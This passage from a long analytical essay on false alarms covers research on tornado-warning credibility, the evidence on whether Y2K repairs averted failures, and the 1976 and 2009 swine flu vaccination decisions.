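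In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017), Simmons defended accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, because tornadoes are more likely to kill where false alarms are common. His own paper with Sutter gives this argument little support, because the two concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by making that trade or its reverse. Brooks and Correia's model suggests that lowering the detection rate by 17 percentage points would lower the false-alarm ratio by about eight. Cho and Kurdzo's estimates imply that this eight-point reduction would prevent about 5% of casualties, but that a tornado does more than twice as much harm when it loses its warning. Most of the tornadoes that lost their warnings were weak, which makes the trade less bad than it sounds, but it is hard to see a clear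 gain.

People may also learn from disasters that nearly happened, though *False Alarms and Near Misses* reports that the public sometimes finds it difficult to tell these near misses from false alarms. A family whose house has come through several storms unharmed might ignore the next one, or might take more care if they know how close the damage came. The same briefing note advises agencies to explain afterwards why near misses and false alarms occur, since this can make people more willing to accept repeated ones. It adds that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning.

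### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Breznitz studied belief, Lim and colleagues asked people how they respond to warnings, and Simmons and Sutter counted deaths. These measures can diverge widely. In LeClerc's study, the group of students that gave the highest trust ratings complied least. Surveys might also miss an effect as small as the one Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found, especially because most tornado warnings are false everywhere and few Americans can have lived with a reliable service for comparison. Driving-simulator tests of collision alarms are also inconsistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they made little difference.

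The experiments deserve the most weight on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond, because exposure to false alarms was random or nearly random. They suggest that the cry-wolf effect is real but usually small. Its size outside the laboratory remains uncertain, because the casualty studies that find a large effect are also the most vulnerable to bias from unmeasured differences between places.

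### From tornadoes to rare catastrophes

In July 2020 a maintenance crew accidentally set off the warning sirens in Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people below a large dam. A recorded message said that the dam had failed, and residents tried to flee. Nautilus counted eight false alarms there in four years. The mayor says he drives to the evacuation site each time and nobody joins him, and one resident says she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. But the director of the senior centre says it is better prepared than before. Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 divided people in a similar way. One survey respondent said they could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others planned to be readier next time. Equipment and operators caused these alarms, so they are weak evidence of how people treat an expert whose judgement was wrong.

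*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes a few cases of expert judgement. Observers later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, on Guadeloupe, to have been justified, although the feared eruption never came. Failures to warn of deadly eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. These cases suggest that when the stakes are high, failing to warn may damage a warner's credibility more than a false alarm does. But four volcanoes are weak evidence, and the people evacuated on Guadeloupe probably judged the decision more harshly than later observers did.

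The size of the effect for tornadoes is a poor guide to its size for famine, war or pandemics. Families who hear a siren decide within minutes and lose perhaps half an hour if the alarm is false. A government decides over months, may spend billions, and can ask its own experts why the last warning failed. With only one warning a decade, it also can't work out how often warnings are false. Officials will remember one or two notorious cases, as they did when they doubted intelligence warnings after Iraq, and one such case could damage trust far more than the average false tornado alarm. Acting on a famine warning can also prevent the famine, whereas sheltering from a tornado doesn't stop it. When no famine follows a warning, the agency and its donors can therefore disagree in good faith about whether one was coming.

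The findings on wording are more likely to carry over, because the night of extreme cold in LeClerc's game was itself a rare event. They support giving a probability with a recommendation, and adding a comparison with the base rate when the probability is low. A famine analyst might say that the chance of famine is 15%, about five times the usual figure for the season, and that moving food now is worthwhile at any chance above 5%. The experiments tested students and members of the public, so it is uncertain whether a finance minister would respond the same way.

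## Y2K and the problem of showing what repairs prevented

Programmers spent years repairing computers for 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong that day. People have argued ever since about whether Y2K was an averted disaster or a false alarm, because the repairs removed most of the evidence of what would have happened without them. This is called the preparedness paradox, and researchers have a better chance of resolving it for Y2K than for most threats. Some countries and millions of small firms did little to prepare, so their results can be compared with everyone else's. Programmers can also copy an unrepaired program, set the clock forward and see what happens, whereas no one can rerun a drought this way.

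### The fault and the repairs

For a woman born in 1960, a program with two-digit years calculates an age of 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, and 00 − 60 = −60 a year later. Depending on the rest of the code, the program might crash, print nonsense, or drop the minus sign and treat her as 60. Some systems also failed to recognise 29 February 2000, as the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999) explains. (Most years ending in 00 are not leap years, but those divisible by 400 are.)

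Y2K failures could start well before 1 January 2000. In *The Millennium Bug*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) describes working in 1986 for a bank that was installing new accounting software. His boss noticed that it used two-digit years. The software would mishandle 180-day deposits starting 180 days before the millennium, then 90-day deposits, and finally ordinary accounts. Installation would last until 1990, and the bank would have to start removing the system at most four years later. The directors had already approved the plan, and management reacted furiously to the warning. The boss resigned in 1987, long before the bank had to spend a fortune on the problem he had predicted.

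The thorough repair was to store all four digits, which meant changing every file that held a date and every program that read it. Windowing was cheaper. It left the stored data alone and added a rule for interpreting two-digit years. In an example from The Conversation, the rule reads 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. This rule misreads the birth year of anyone born before 1951, and it fails for dates after 2050. Two systems with different cutoff years can also disagree, so that one reads "40" as 1940 and the other as 2040. Many organisations abroad set their clocks back, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, and left the thorough repair for later.

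The greatest fears concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside medical devices, factory controls and lifts. The New York Review of Books put their number at about 50 billion and called it nearly impossible to find out how many would cause problems. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2–3% would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%. For 50 billion chips, that reduced the expected failures from at least a billion to about 500,000.

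John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's Y2K council, explained the change in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). Most chips turned out not to use the date. Airport runway lights had a problem because the control system that switched them on and off used the date. The chips in the lights did not, so engineers could repair the control system without replacing the lights.

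### What people forecast

The engineers mainly claimed that large programs that calculate with dates, such as those for payrolls, loans and benefits, would stop or give wrong answers unless they were repaired. Anyone with a test machine could check this. Society would have collapsed only if repairs had also finished too late, chips had failed in great numbers, and the failures had spread between power, telephone and banking networks faster than operators could contain them.

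Koskinen said that many of the doomsayers were programmers. Their pessimism had a reasonable basis, since big software projects usually run late. Others, such as the Christian fundamentalist writer Gary North, already held apocalyptic beliefs. *The Y2K scare*, by the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), notes that few policymakers took North seriously, but that extremists like him let advocates of massive repairs present themselves as the sensible centre.

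Most official forecasts were vague. Senator Robert Bennett said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether Y2K would be a bump in the road or cause a major worldwide recession, as FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* records. The OECD thought significant short-term economic harm likely, with much uncertainty about its extent. Anderson was unusual in giving probabilities, at a Cambridge University seminar in July 1998:

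- 5% for serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than 48 hours or a failure of the banking system;
- 15% for lesser but significant disruption, such as the loss of utilities in some parts of the country;
- 60% for disruption caused indirectly by business failures overseas;
- 20% for no measurable economic damage.

He considered these views fairly typical of engineers working on Y2K. The outcome was close to the last of the four, so his forecast was too gloomy but hardly discredited, since events with a 20% chance happen all the time. He also changed his mind before the deadline. By December 1999 an audit of the university's systems had persuaded him that the risks in Britain were minor. (In 1996 he had bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, partly because of Y2K. The well had since broken, and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it.)

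Many officials had become more confident too. Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*, and from September 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted few serious disruptions, if any. These reassurances got less attention than the earlier alarm. Umpleby (2001) reports in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that journalists, asked why they hadn't publicised them, replied that good news is no news. Anderson's warnings of 1997–98 likewise got massive coverage, but journalists found his later reassurance boring.

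### What the repairs cost

The Senate committee collected most of the estimates below. Quiggin reports the Australian one.

| Estimate by | Covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
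| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |
| Australian officials | Australia | A$12 billion |

Only the federal figure comes from anything resembling financial accounts. Koskinen also favoured an estimate of $200 billion for worldwide spending, which he reached by assuming that the United States had spent about half the total. Quiggin suspects that even the Australian figure is too high, because the national government budgeted only A$530 million for repairs, though it repaired its systems more thoroughly than most.

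The totals also include equipment that organisations would soon have bought anyway. Koskinen said that many companies replaced old systems two or three years early instead of repairing them, and that federal agencies did so in 20–25% of cases. For these systems, Y2K added only the cost of buying early. Anyone who calls the money wasted therefore has to start from a total that is uncertain by a factor of more than two and subtract an unknown amount for useful upgrades.

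### What failed

More than 70% of companies surveyed before the rollover had already had Y2K glitches, according to a passage Quiggin quotes from the final report of Koskinen's council, and the public knew about almost none of them. Some of the repairs also caused problems. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to fix Y2K problems garbled the utility bills, and 20,000 customers got theirs a month late. In Milwaukee, a software update put so many errors in the phone book's government listings that the publisher agreed to reprint the listings.

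The most serious American failure after midnight was in a military intelligence system. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the Defense Department could not process data from one of its satellite systems and relied on backup procedures until 3 January. Air traffic control's wind-shear alert systems failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. By mid-February doctors and other providers had sent Medicare contractors at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly because they hadn't upgraded their software. Louisiana's system for checking Medicaid eligibility was down for about ten hours on 29 February.

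The Senate committee also listed incidents in dozens of other countries. A court system in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999, a university in South Korea issued certificates dated 1900, and a system failure at a Ukrainian nuclear plant cut its output by 45%. The committee could not verify these reports or confirm that Y2K had caused each incident. But 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, told the International Y2K Cooperation Center that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many. Y2K managers from governments and large companies met in California in late January 2000. According to Umpleby's figures from the meeting, 80% of failures were insignificant, 16% interrupted a service briefly, and 4% interrupted a service significantly.

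One of the worst failures went unnoticed for more than four months. Software at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used a pregnant woman's age to help estimate her risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From 4 January to 24 May 2000 it calculated ages wrongly, and the hospital told 150 women that their risk was low when it was high. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had abortions later than they would have otherwise, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. Staff noticed odd results but attributed them to a different mix of patients, and the error was found only in a routine audit. An inquiry found that the screening service's earlier success had made staff overconfident.

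### The countries and firms that did little

Quiggin argues that places that neglected repairs did not suffer the disaster that repairs were supposed to have prevented elsewhere. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Taskforce 2000, a British private-sector group, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but Italy had no serious breakdown. Anderson had noticed earlier that large British companies were spending hundreds of millions while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing, and he concluded that the two groups couldn't both be right.

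Small firms provide a second test. The Senate committee cites surveys that found computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain and more than 15% of small businesses in France. Few of these failures seem to have done much damage.

Quiggin also points to evidence from before the rollover. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, when many organisations' accounting systems were already handling dates in 2000, which implied roughly twice as many failures in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he argues, the best estimate for 2000 was zero. The lack of reported failures is good evidence against a general collapse but much weaker evidence against a handful of serious failures. If one critical failure was expected in 1999 and two in 2000, there was still about a 37% chance that 1999 would pass without any.

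### Four explanations for the quiet

One reply is that less prepared countries depended less on computers. Koskinen said that power and telephone systems in many countries still used manual or analogue controls, which did not process dates. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. It attributed the difference partly to dependence on computers, but the figures are already adjusted for the number of systems, so dependence alone cannot explain a 159-fold range. Quiggin accepts the reply for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that the fault should have been worst where old mainframes were still common. The reply is fairly convincing for much of the developing world but weak for Western Europe.

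Shared repairs better explain how late starters got by. In 1996 experts expected repairs to mainframe code to cost $1 to $2 a line, rising to over $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce, but automated tools cut the cost to a few pennies. Engineers spent about a year testing lifts before concluding that they were safe, after which any country could leave its lifts alone. Software companies also sent the same patches to customers everywhere, including those who had made no plans. Quiggin objects that if late starters could rely on this work, Australia should have waited too. He has a point, but somebody had to do the early testing, and patches for packaged software were little help to a bank that had spent years modifying its own software.

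Some of the countries that seemed to be doing nothing about Y2K were making repairs. Umpleby reports that when Italy's Y2K coordinator began contacting the main utilities, they told him the problem was already fixed. Multinational companies had been working with their Italian suppliers without telling the government. In the spring of 1999 Russia's nuclear monitoring systems still had the fault, and American and European engineers helped to repair essential equipment. Russian operators also ran some power stations by hand. These cases weaken the comparison between countries, because government programmes are a poor measure of how much repair took place. But the evidence is mostly what Y2K managers told each other at a conference, and nobody counted the repairs.

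The last reply is that people fixed failures quickly. Koskinen's council gave this explanation for the small firms, and it largely concedes Quiggin's case, because he had recommended "fix on failure" for most systems all along. The cost-loss rule helps to show where he was right. Umpleby says that repairs usually cost an organisation less than 1% of its operating revenue, and often less than half of that. Suppose they cost 0.5%. A bank that would lose 10% of its yearly revenue if its systems failed should repair them if the chance of failure is above 5%. A shop that could write receipts by hand for a few days, and lose only 0.5%, should wait unless failure is certain. (Both losses are invented, but the difference between them seems realistic.)

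Waiting for large systems to fail before fixing them was a poor strategy, since US federal programmers started coordinated work in 1995 and were still working in mid-1999. It also relied on someone noticing the failure. A frozen cash register is obvious within seconds, but the Sheffield software kept printing plausible results.

### What the evidence can bear

Governments never seriously checked whether they had spent too much. Quiggin complains that Australia's official account of its programme ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. The Senate committee judged the spending justified because the threat had looked so dire in 1998 and early 1999. That may justify the decision, but it doesn't show what the money prevented. GAO drew management lessons from the repairs but did not test how many had been necessary. The UK government called its own review *Modernising Government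 in Action: Realising the Benefits of Y2K* (2000). The official reviewers had all run, overseen or urged on the work. Quiggin also had a stake, because he had predicted in print in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble.

Auditors could have gathered better evidence by drawing a random sample of old programs, running unrepaired copies with the clock set to 2000, and estimating the cost of each failure. Organisations ran many such tests for their own purposes, but Anderson complains that they refused to share the results. Koskinen said Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its systems would have stopped without repairs. That figure doesn't show how long the systems would have been down or how much harm people would have suffered.

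Anderson's audit of Cambridge is the closest thing to the missing study. The university has over a hundred departments, institutes and colleges, which run everything from hospital clinics to particle accelerators. Suppliers had patched the most expensive equipment, such as medical scanners, in time. He found that none of the systems the university had to replace would have caused a catastrophe by failing. If an electronic door system failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary metal lock in half an hour. He concluded that most of the effort had been wasted. The audit can't show what would have happened if the suppliers had done nothing, and its findings may not apply to organizations like banks, which can't suspend their work the way a university can by sending its students home.

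The engineers were right about large financial and benefits systems, which calculated with dates constantly. Owners found faults when they tested these systems, and some systems that people had missed did fail. Repairs probably averted disaster for some banks and benefits offices, and early testing made later repairs much cheaper. The evidence doesn't support the claim that repairs averted national blackouts or social collapse, because few chips were vulnerable and poorly prepared countries kept their power on. Quiggin's view that most of the money was wasted is plausible for small firms and office equipment, and paying experts to inspect fax machines was probably unnecessary. But nobody knows how much of the total was spent on these rather than on bank mainframes.

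### The hoax story

The accusation of fraud appeared almost at once. On 6 January 2000, the New Zealand columnist Keith Rankin (2000) used *Rankin On Thursday* to answer people who called the bug a conspiracy by computer consultants. Some consultants surely oversold their services, but many organisations did the work with their own staff, and software companies gave away many of the patches. Even Quiggin, the best-known academic critic, thinks that people who stood to profit only amplified a concern that was already well developed.

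People soon used the story against experts who had nothing to do with Y2K. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, recalls that self-described climate sceptics mostly went along with the Y2K consensus until the date had passed. On 15 January 2000, the IPA, an Australian think tank, began using Y2K as an example of exaggerated alarm. The Conversation reports that opponents of vaccination also cite it as a reason to distrust experts. These examples don't show that the story changed anyone's mind.

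The warners seem to have suffered little. The International Y2K Cooperation Center had always planned to close on 1 March 2000. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reports that Koskinen's council disbanded that spring, once the leap day had passed. Quiggin found no lawsuits or other attempts to blame people who had overspent. Umpleby thought that the standing of computer staff had risen, though he was reporting the views of people who had led the repairs. Later technology budgets would be hard to interpret because the dot-com crash began within months.

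Quiggin and Koskinen give nearly the same explanation of why so few people argued for doing less. A manager who skipped repairs would save some money but take the blame if that decision proved wrong. Koskinen joked that after a major failure no executive could say, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right." Quiggin thinks fear of lawsuits made this pressure strongest in English-speaking countries. But Sweden had the highest adjusted spending, and some analysts believed Denmark and the Netherlands spent as much per person as the United States, so fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation.

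### What the deadline did

The fixed date made it much easier to get people to act. No government could postpone 1 January 2000, and everyone who depended on someone else's computers faced the same deadline. The share of critical systems that were ready at the main US federal agencies rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% by December 1999.

The same date also made the warnings easy to ridicule. People could see within an hour of midnight in New Zealand and Australia that predictions of the end of civilisation had failed, and many took this to mean that Y2K had never been a serious threat. But Gartner had expected only some of the failures at the rollover, with others continuing into 2003. The Senate committee had been closed for almost three months when the Sheffield hospital found its error.

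The warners also had no second chance, since nobody could warn about the year 2000 again after it arrived. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone involved had changed their mind. The closest thing to a second test will come in 2038, when the count of seconds since 1970 grows too large for the 32 binary digits that older Unix systems use to store it.

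## Swine flu in 1976 and 2009, when the threat was milder than feared

The American swine flu scare of 1976 is easier to classify than Y2K. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a virus that had apparently stopped spreading months before the first injection, so the vaccine can't explain why no pandemic came. In 2009 a different swine flu virus did cause a pandemic. It killed far fewer people than governments had planned for, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to the benefit of drug companies.

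The fullest account of the 1976 decision is *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by two Harvard professors, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg. Joseph Califano, who became US Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare in January 1977, asked them to work out what had happened so that he could do better next time. They reconstructed the meetings from official files and interviews, and tried to get at least three people's recollections of each.

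### Thirteen sick soldiers

In January 1976 many new recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the flu cases were caused by the strain already circulating that winter, but on 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in the dead man and three others. Later tests found nine more cases and suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus.

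Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 would have had antibodies to it. The virus also differed from ordinary flu in both its surface proteins, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had just written in the New York Times that pandemics came every 11 years, a theory based on the gaps between 1946, 1957 and 1968. But by early March nobody had found the virus spreading between people outside Fort Dix.

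CDC's outside vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Manufacturers had just finished the next winter's flu vaccine, which they grew in hens' eggs. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain that the industry usually slaughtered its roosters at that point and then could make no more vaccine for several months. (David Sencer was CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar ran the vaccination programme.) The advisers therefore had to decide quickly whether to order a new vaccine, but they could decide later whether to give it to anyone.

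### How a small chance became a plan for everyone

Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the other advisers put the chance between 2% and 20%, but they kept these figures to themselves because they regarded them as personal judgement and not science. The uncertainty largely disappeared as the advice moved up through the government.

| Date in 1976 | Speaker or writer | The threat as described |
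|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most advisers, privately | 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 March | Sencer, in a memo to his superiors | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | David Mathews, Califano's predecessor, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, to the press | "Very real possibility" of an epidemic |
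| 19 July | Theodore Cooper, the top health official under Mathews, to Ford | Still "possible", probability "unknown" |

Mathews asked how likely a deadly pandemic was, and an official told him the probability was unknown. He took this to mean that it was above zero, which he thought was enough reason to act. In his view, no politician could tell voters after a deadly pandemic that the government had decided to save the money because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

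Mathews's note also merged two questions: whether a pandemic would come, and whether it would be severe. If, for example, a pandemic had a 10% chance of coming and then a 10% chance of being severe, the chance of another 1918 would have been 1%. Kilbourne himself expected a fairly mild disease. Sencer and Millar maintain that CDC deliberately played down 1918 and that one of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. Their claim about CDC is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, which gave the 1918 death toll among its opening facts.

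The memo set out four options and recommended spending $134 million to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. Sencer argued that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. One of Ford's aides thought the memo would leak if the president refused, and called it "a gun to our head". Ford wanted to hear from scientists, so on 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands on the plan, and every hand went up. He then offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody came. One of the experts later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. Ford announced the programme to the press that afternoon with Salk and Sabin beside him.

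### The question nobody answered

At the March meeting Russell Alexander, a public health professor from Seattle, had asked what evidence would lead CDC to stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question, and nobody invited Alexander to meet Ford. Alexander was mild-mannered, and some of the others barely remembered him raising the question.

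CDC had a serious argument against waiting. A vaccine takes about two weeks to produce immunity, and air travellers could carry flu across the country in that time. Sencer's staff estimated that most states would need two to three months to vaccinate everyone, while a pandemic strain could spread widely in less than two. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that, in estimating the vaccination time, the staff assumed that clinics would close on Sundays and that emergency workers could not be trained in advance. One state health commissioner told them that in six weeks he could have vaccinated everyone who was reachable.

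By June the case for waiting was stronger. The southern hemisphere's flu season was under way without swine flu, and trials had shown that a single dose worked poorly in children. Sabin now wanted to store the vaccine and train local volunteers to give it if the virus returned. Most of the advisers still voted to go ahead, partly because state officials said their plans were too far along to change.

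In July Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. That would have been true after almost any amount of good news. Fineberg observes in *Swine flu of 1976* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2009) that an event is "possible" whether its odds are one in ten or one in a million. Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser had instead started by putting the probability of a pandemic at 10%, and thought that if one was coming there was an 80% chance somebody would find another case by July. When none turned up, Bayes' rule would have cut the estimate to about 2%.

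### Insurers, coincidental deaths and a rare paralysis

The programme nearly ended before it began because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who then refused to bottle the vaccine. The insurers worried less about the vaccine's safety than about the cost of defending millions of claims, including baseless ones. Congress was unsympathetic until early August, when people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of a mysterious respiratory illness, later known as Legionnaires' disease. CDC ruled out swine flu within days, but Congress still passed a law making the federal government the defendant in any lawsuit over the vaccine. Sencer and Millar believe the manufacturers' demand for protection persuaded the public that something was wrong with the vaccine. This is plausible, though they offer no survey evidence.

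Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh shortly after getting injections at the same clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination, and news agencies began counting deaths. Millar then explained that about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day. With millions of injections, some people were bound to die soon after getting one. CDC's staff had expected such coincidences but hadn't prepared the public, partly because they feared a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

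In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes a spreading, occasionally fatal paralysis. More reports followed, and CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states. Early results suggested that vaccinated people were at higher risk. Because officials could not yet state the risk, they could not ask people to consent to it, so Cooper suspended the programme on 16 December. By then more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season.

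CDC soon estimated the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 vaccinations and the risk of death from it at 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that implies about 380 cases and 20 deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review, puts the 1976 excess at one case per 100,000 and reports that later studies disagree about whether flu vaccines cause the syndrome at all. In a severe pandemic, hardly anyone would have noticed a risk this small. But the programme had no benefit to outweigh it, because only one new swine flu case that autumn, in Missouri, had no clear link to pigs.

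### Was the decision reasonable?

The forecast, the plan and the injuries of 1976 were separate problems, though critics usually treat them as a single blunder. The advisers' private forecasts still look fairly reasonable, because one winter without a pandemic is only weak evidence against a 10% chance of one. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) cites a later calculation that each infected person at Fort Dix passed the virus to an average of 1.1 or 1.2 others. That is barely above 1, the level an outbreak must exceed to sustain itself, and the virus probably spread more easily in crowded barracks than it would have outside. Nobody had this estimate in 1976. The forecasting errors were Kilbourne's confidence in 11-year cycles and the way officials interpreted the other advisers' odds.

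The cost-loss rule supports making the vaccine. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody took precautions. If the $135 million programme prevented half of that loss, it would be worth the money whenever the probability of an epidemic was above 4.5%. The vaccine alone cost about $100 million, and buying it kept open the option of using it.

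Vaccinating everyone was much harder to justify. Schoenbaum and colleagues found that even with a 10% chance of an epidemic, offering vaccine to the whole population did not give the best return. A programme for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted. In an August Gallup poll, only 53% of Americans said they intended to be vaccinated, and fewer than a third of adults eventually were. By then the chance of an epidemic was probably well below 10%.

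Michael Hattwick, who ran CDC's monitoring of vaccine side effects, had expected some neurological complications and had listed Guillain-Barré syndrome among the likely ones, though the size of the risk was a surprise. Nobody had decided what CDC would do if he found any.

It therefore looks reasonable to have ordered the vaccine in March, but not to have started mass injections in October without a second outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg largely agree. They would have accepted Sencer's plan if the start of vaccination had depended on a clear trigger, such as another outbreak of a given size. Sencer and Millar still think it better to overreact when lives are at stake, although they concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate. The best argument for their view is that a trigger might have come too late. If the virus had returned in September and killed thousands while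 the vaccine sat in refrigerators, the CDC would have faced a far worse scandal. Krause, who backed the programme as head of the government's infectious disease institute, later faced the opposite accusation, of responding too slowly to AIDS.

### What the false alarm cost

Sencer lost his job as CDC director in February 1977. Officials in Califano's department thought swine flu had made him less effective, but also that more than ten years as director was long enough. News of his removal leaked during a televised meeting about flu vaccine, and reporters assumed Califano had fired him on the spot. CDC survived, and Califano chose Sencer's deputy, William Foege, to run it.

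People who believed the 1976 vaccine had injured them filed more than 4,000 claims, and the government paid roughly $90 million. Manufacturers still wanted federal protection before joining another mass campaign. Congress gave them broad immunity in a 2005 law on public health emergencies, and the government applied that law to the 2009 vaccine.

If anything, federal interest in flu vaccination grew. In early 1978 the Carter administration asked Congress for $15 million to vaccinate people at high risk, which the government had not funded before 1976. Some members of a Senate health subcommittee scoffed at the proposal as an idea from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". Congress had not approved the money when Neustadt and Fineberg finished their study.

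The evidence on public trust is poor. A television science reporter said that CDC had lost its innocence, and the agency's next proposals were expected to meet accusations of crying wolf. The effect on the general public was thought to be probably small, though nobody had good information. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* repeats a claim that the episode set off an "enduring public backlash" against flu vaccination. Testing that claim would require comparable surveys from before and after 1976, which nobody seems to have.

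Weekly injections rose from 2.4 million during the Pittsburgh scare to 6.4 million a month later, then fell to 2.3 million in December, so the figures don't show a simple loss of confidence even during the programme. Pittsburgh eventually vaccinated nearly 43% of its adults, compared with 23% in Philadelphia and 10% in Houston. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that the beliefs and competence of local health officials mattered most, although they had only informal evidence.

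### The bird flu death tolls of 2005

Nearly thirty years later, experts were warning about H5N1, a bird flu virus that had been spreading in Asian poultry since 2003. It killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. In September 2005 David Nabarro, the UN's new coordinator for avian flu, said that a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. The next day a WHO spokesman gave a range of 2 million to 7.4 million. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told The Guardian that scaling the death toll of the 1918 flu to the modern population would give around 200 million deaths.

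The highest of these numbers is about 100 times the lowest, mainly because the forecasters assumed pandemics of different severity. The forecasts estimated how many people would die if a pandemic came, without estimating how likely one was. H5N1 had killed fewer than 300 people by the end of 2009. This doesn't refute the forecasts, because the pandemic they assumed never came, but anyone who remembered only "150 million" had good reason to be sceptical the next time.

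### The 2009 declaration

In April 2009 laboratories in North America identified a new H1N1 flu virus with genes from pig viruses. Unlike the Fort Dix virus, it was already spreading in several places. Early reports from Mexico made it look deadlier than it was because doctors mostly tested patients ill enough to be in hospital. That May, Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* that officials have to act while the threat still looks modest, accepting small but nearly certain harms to guard against a large, uncertain one.

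WHO had a six-phase scale for pandemic flu, and the upper phases depended on where the virus was spreading. Phase 5 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, a pandemic, also required them in a country in another region. The number of deaths didn't affect the phase. Fineberg complained in the Bulletin interview that the scale reflected how likely a pandemic was and not how severe it would be, whereas the hurricane scale measures wind strength. He also wanted officials to keep the option of lowering the phase.

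WHO moved to phase 6 on 11 June, when countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases and 144 deaths. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic as moderate in severity. But some European governments had signed contracts that activated their vaccine orders at phase 6. The spread of the virus therefore triggered the orders, although the vaccine's value also depended on how dangerous the virus was.

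In July 2009 the British government published a planning figure of up to 65,000 deaths. This was a reasonable worst case, much like the IPC's "risk of famine", but newspapers often reported it as a prediction. As evidence arrived, officials cut the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, which they could not have done with Cooper's "unknown". Dame Deirdre Hine's official review the following year counted 457 British deaths.

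Governments had ordered enough vaccine for two doses per person, but most adults turned out to need only one. Much of the vaccine also arrived after the autumn peak. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. In the United States, about 40 million doses had expired by mid-2010.

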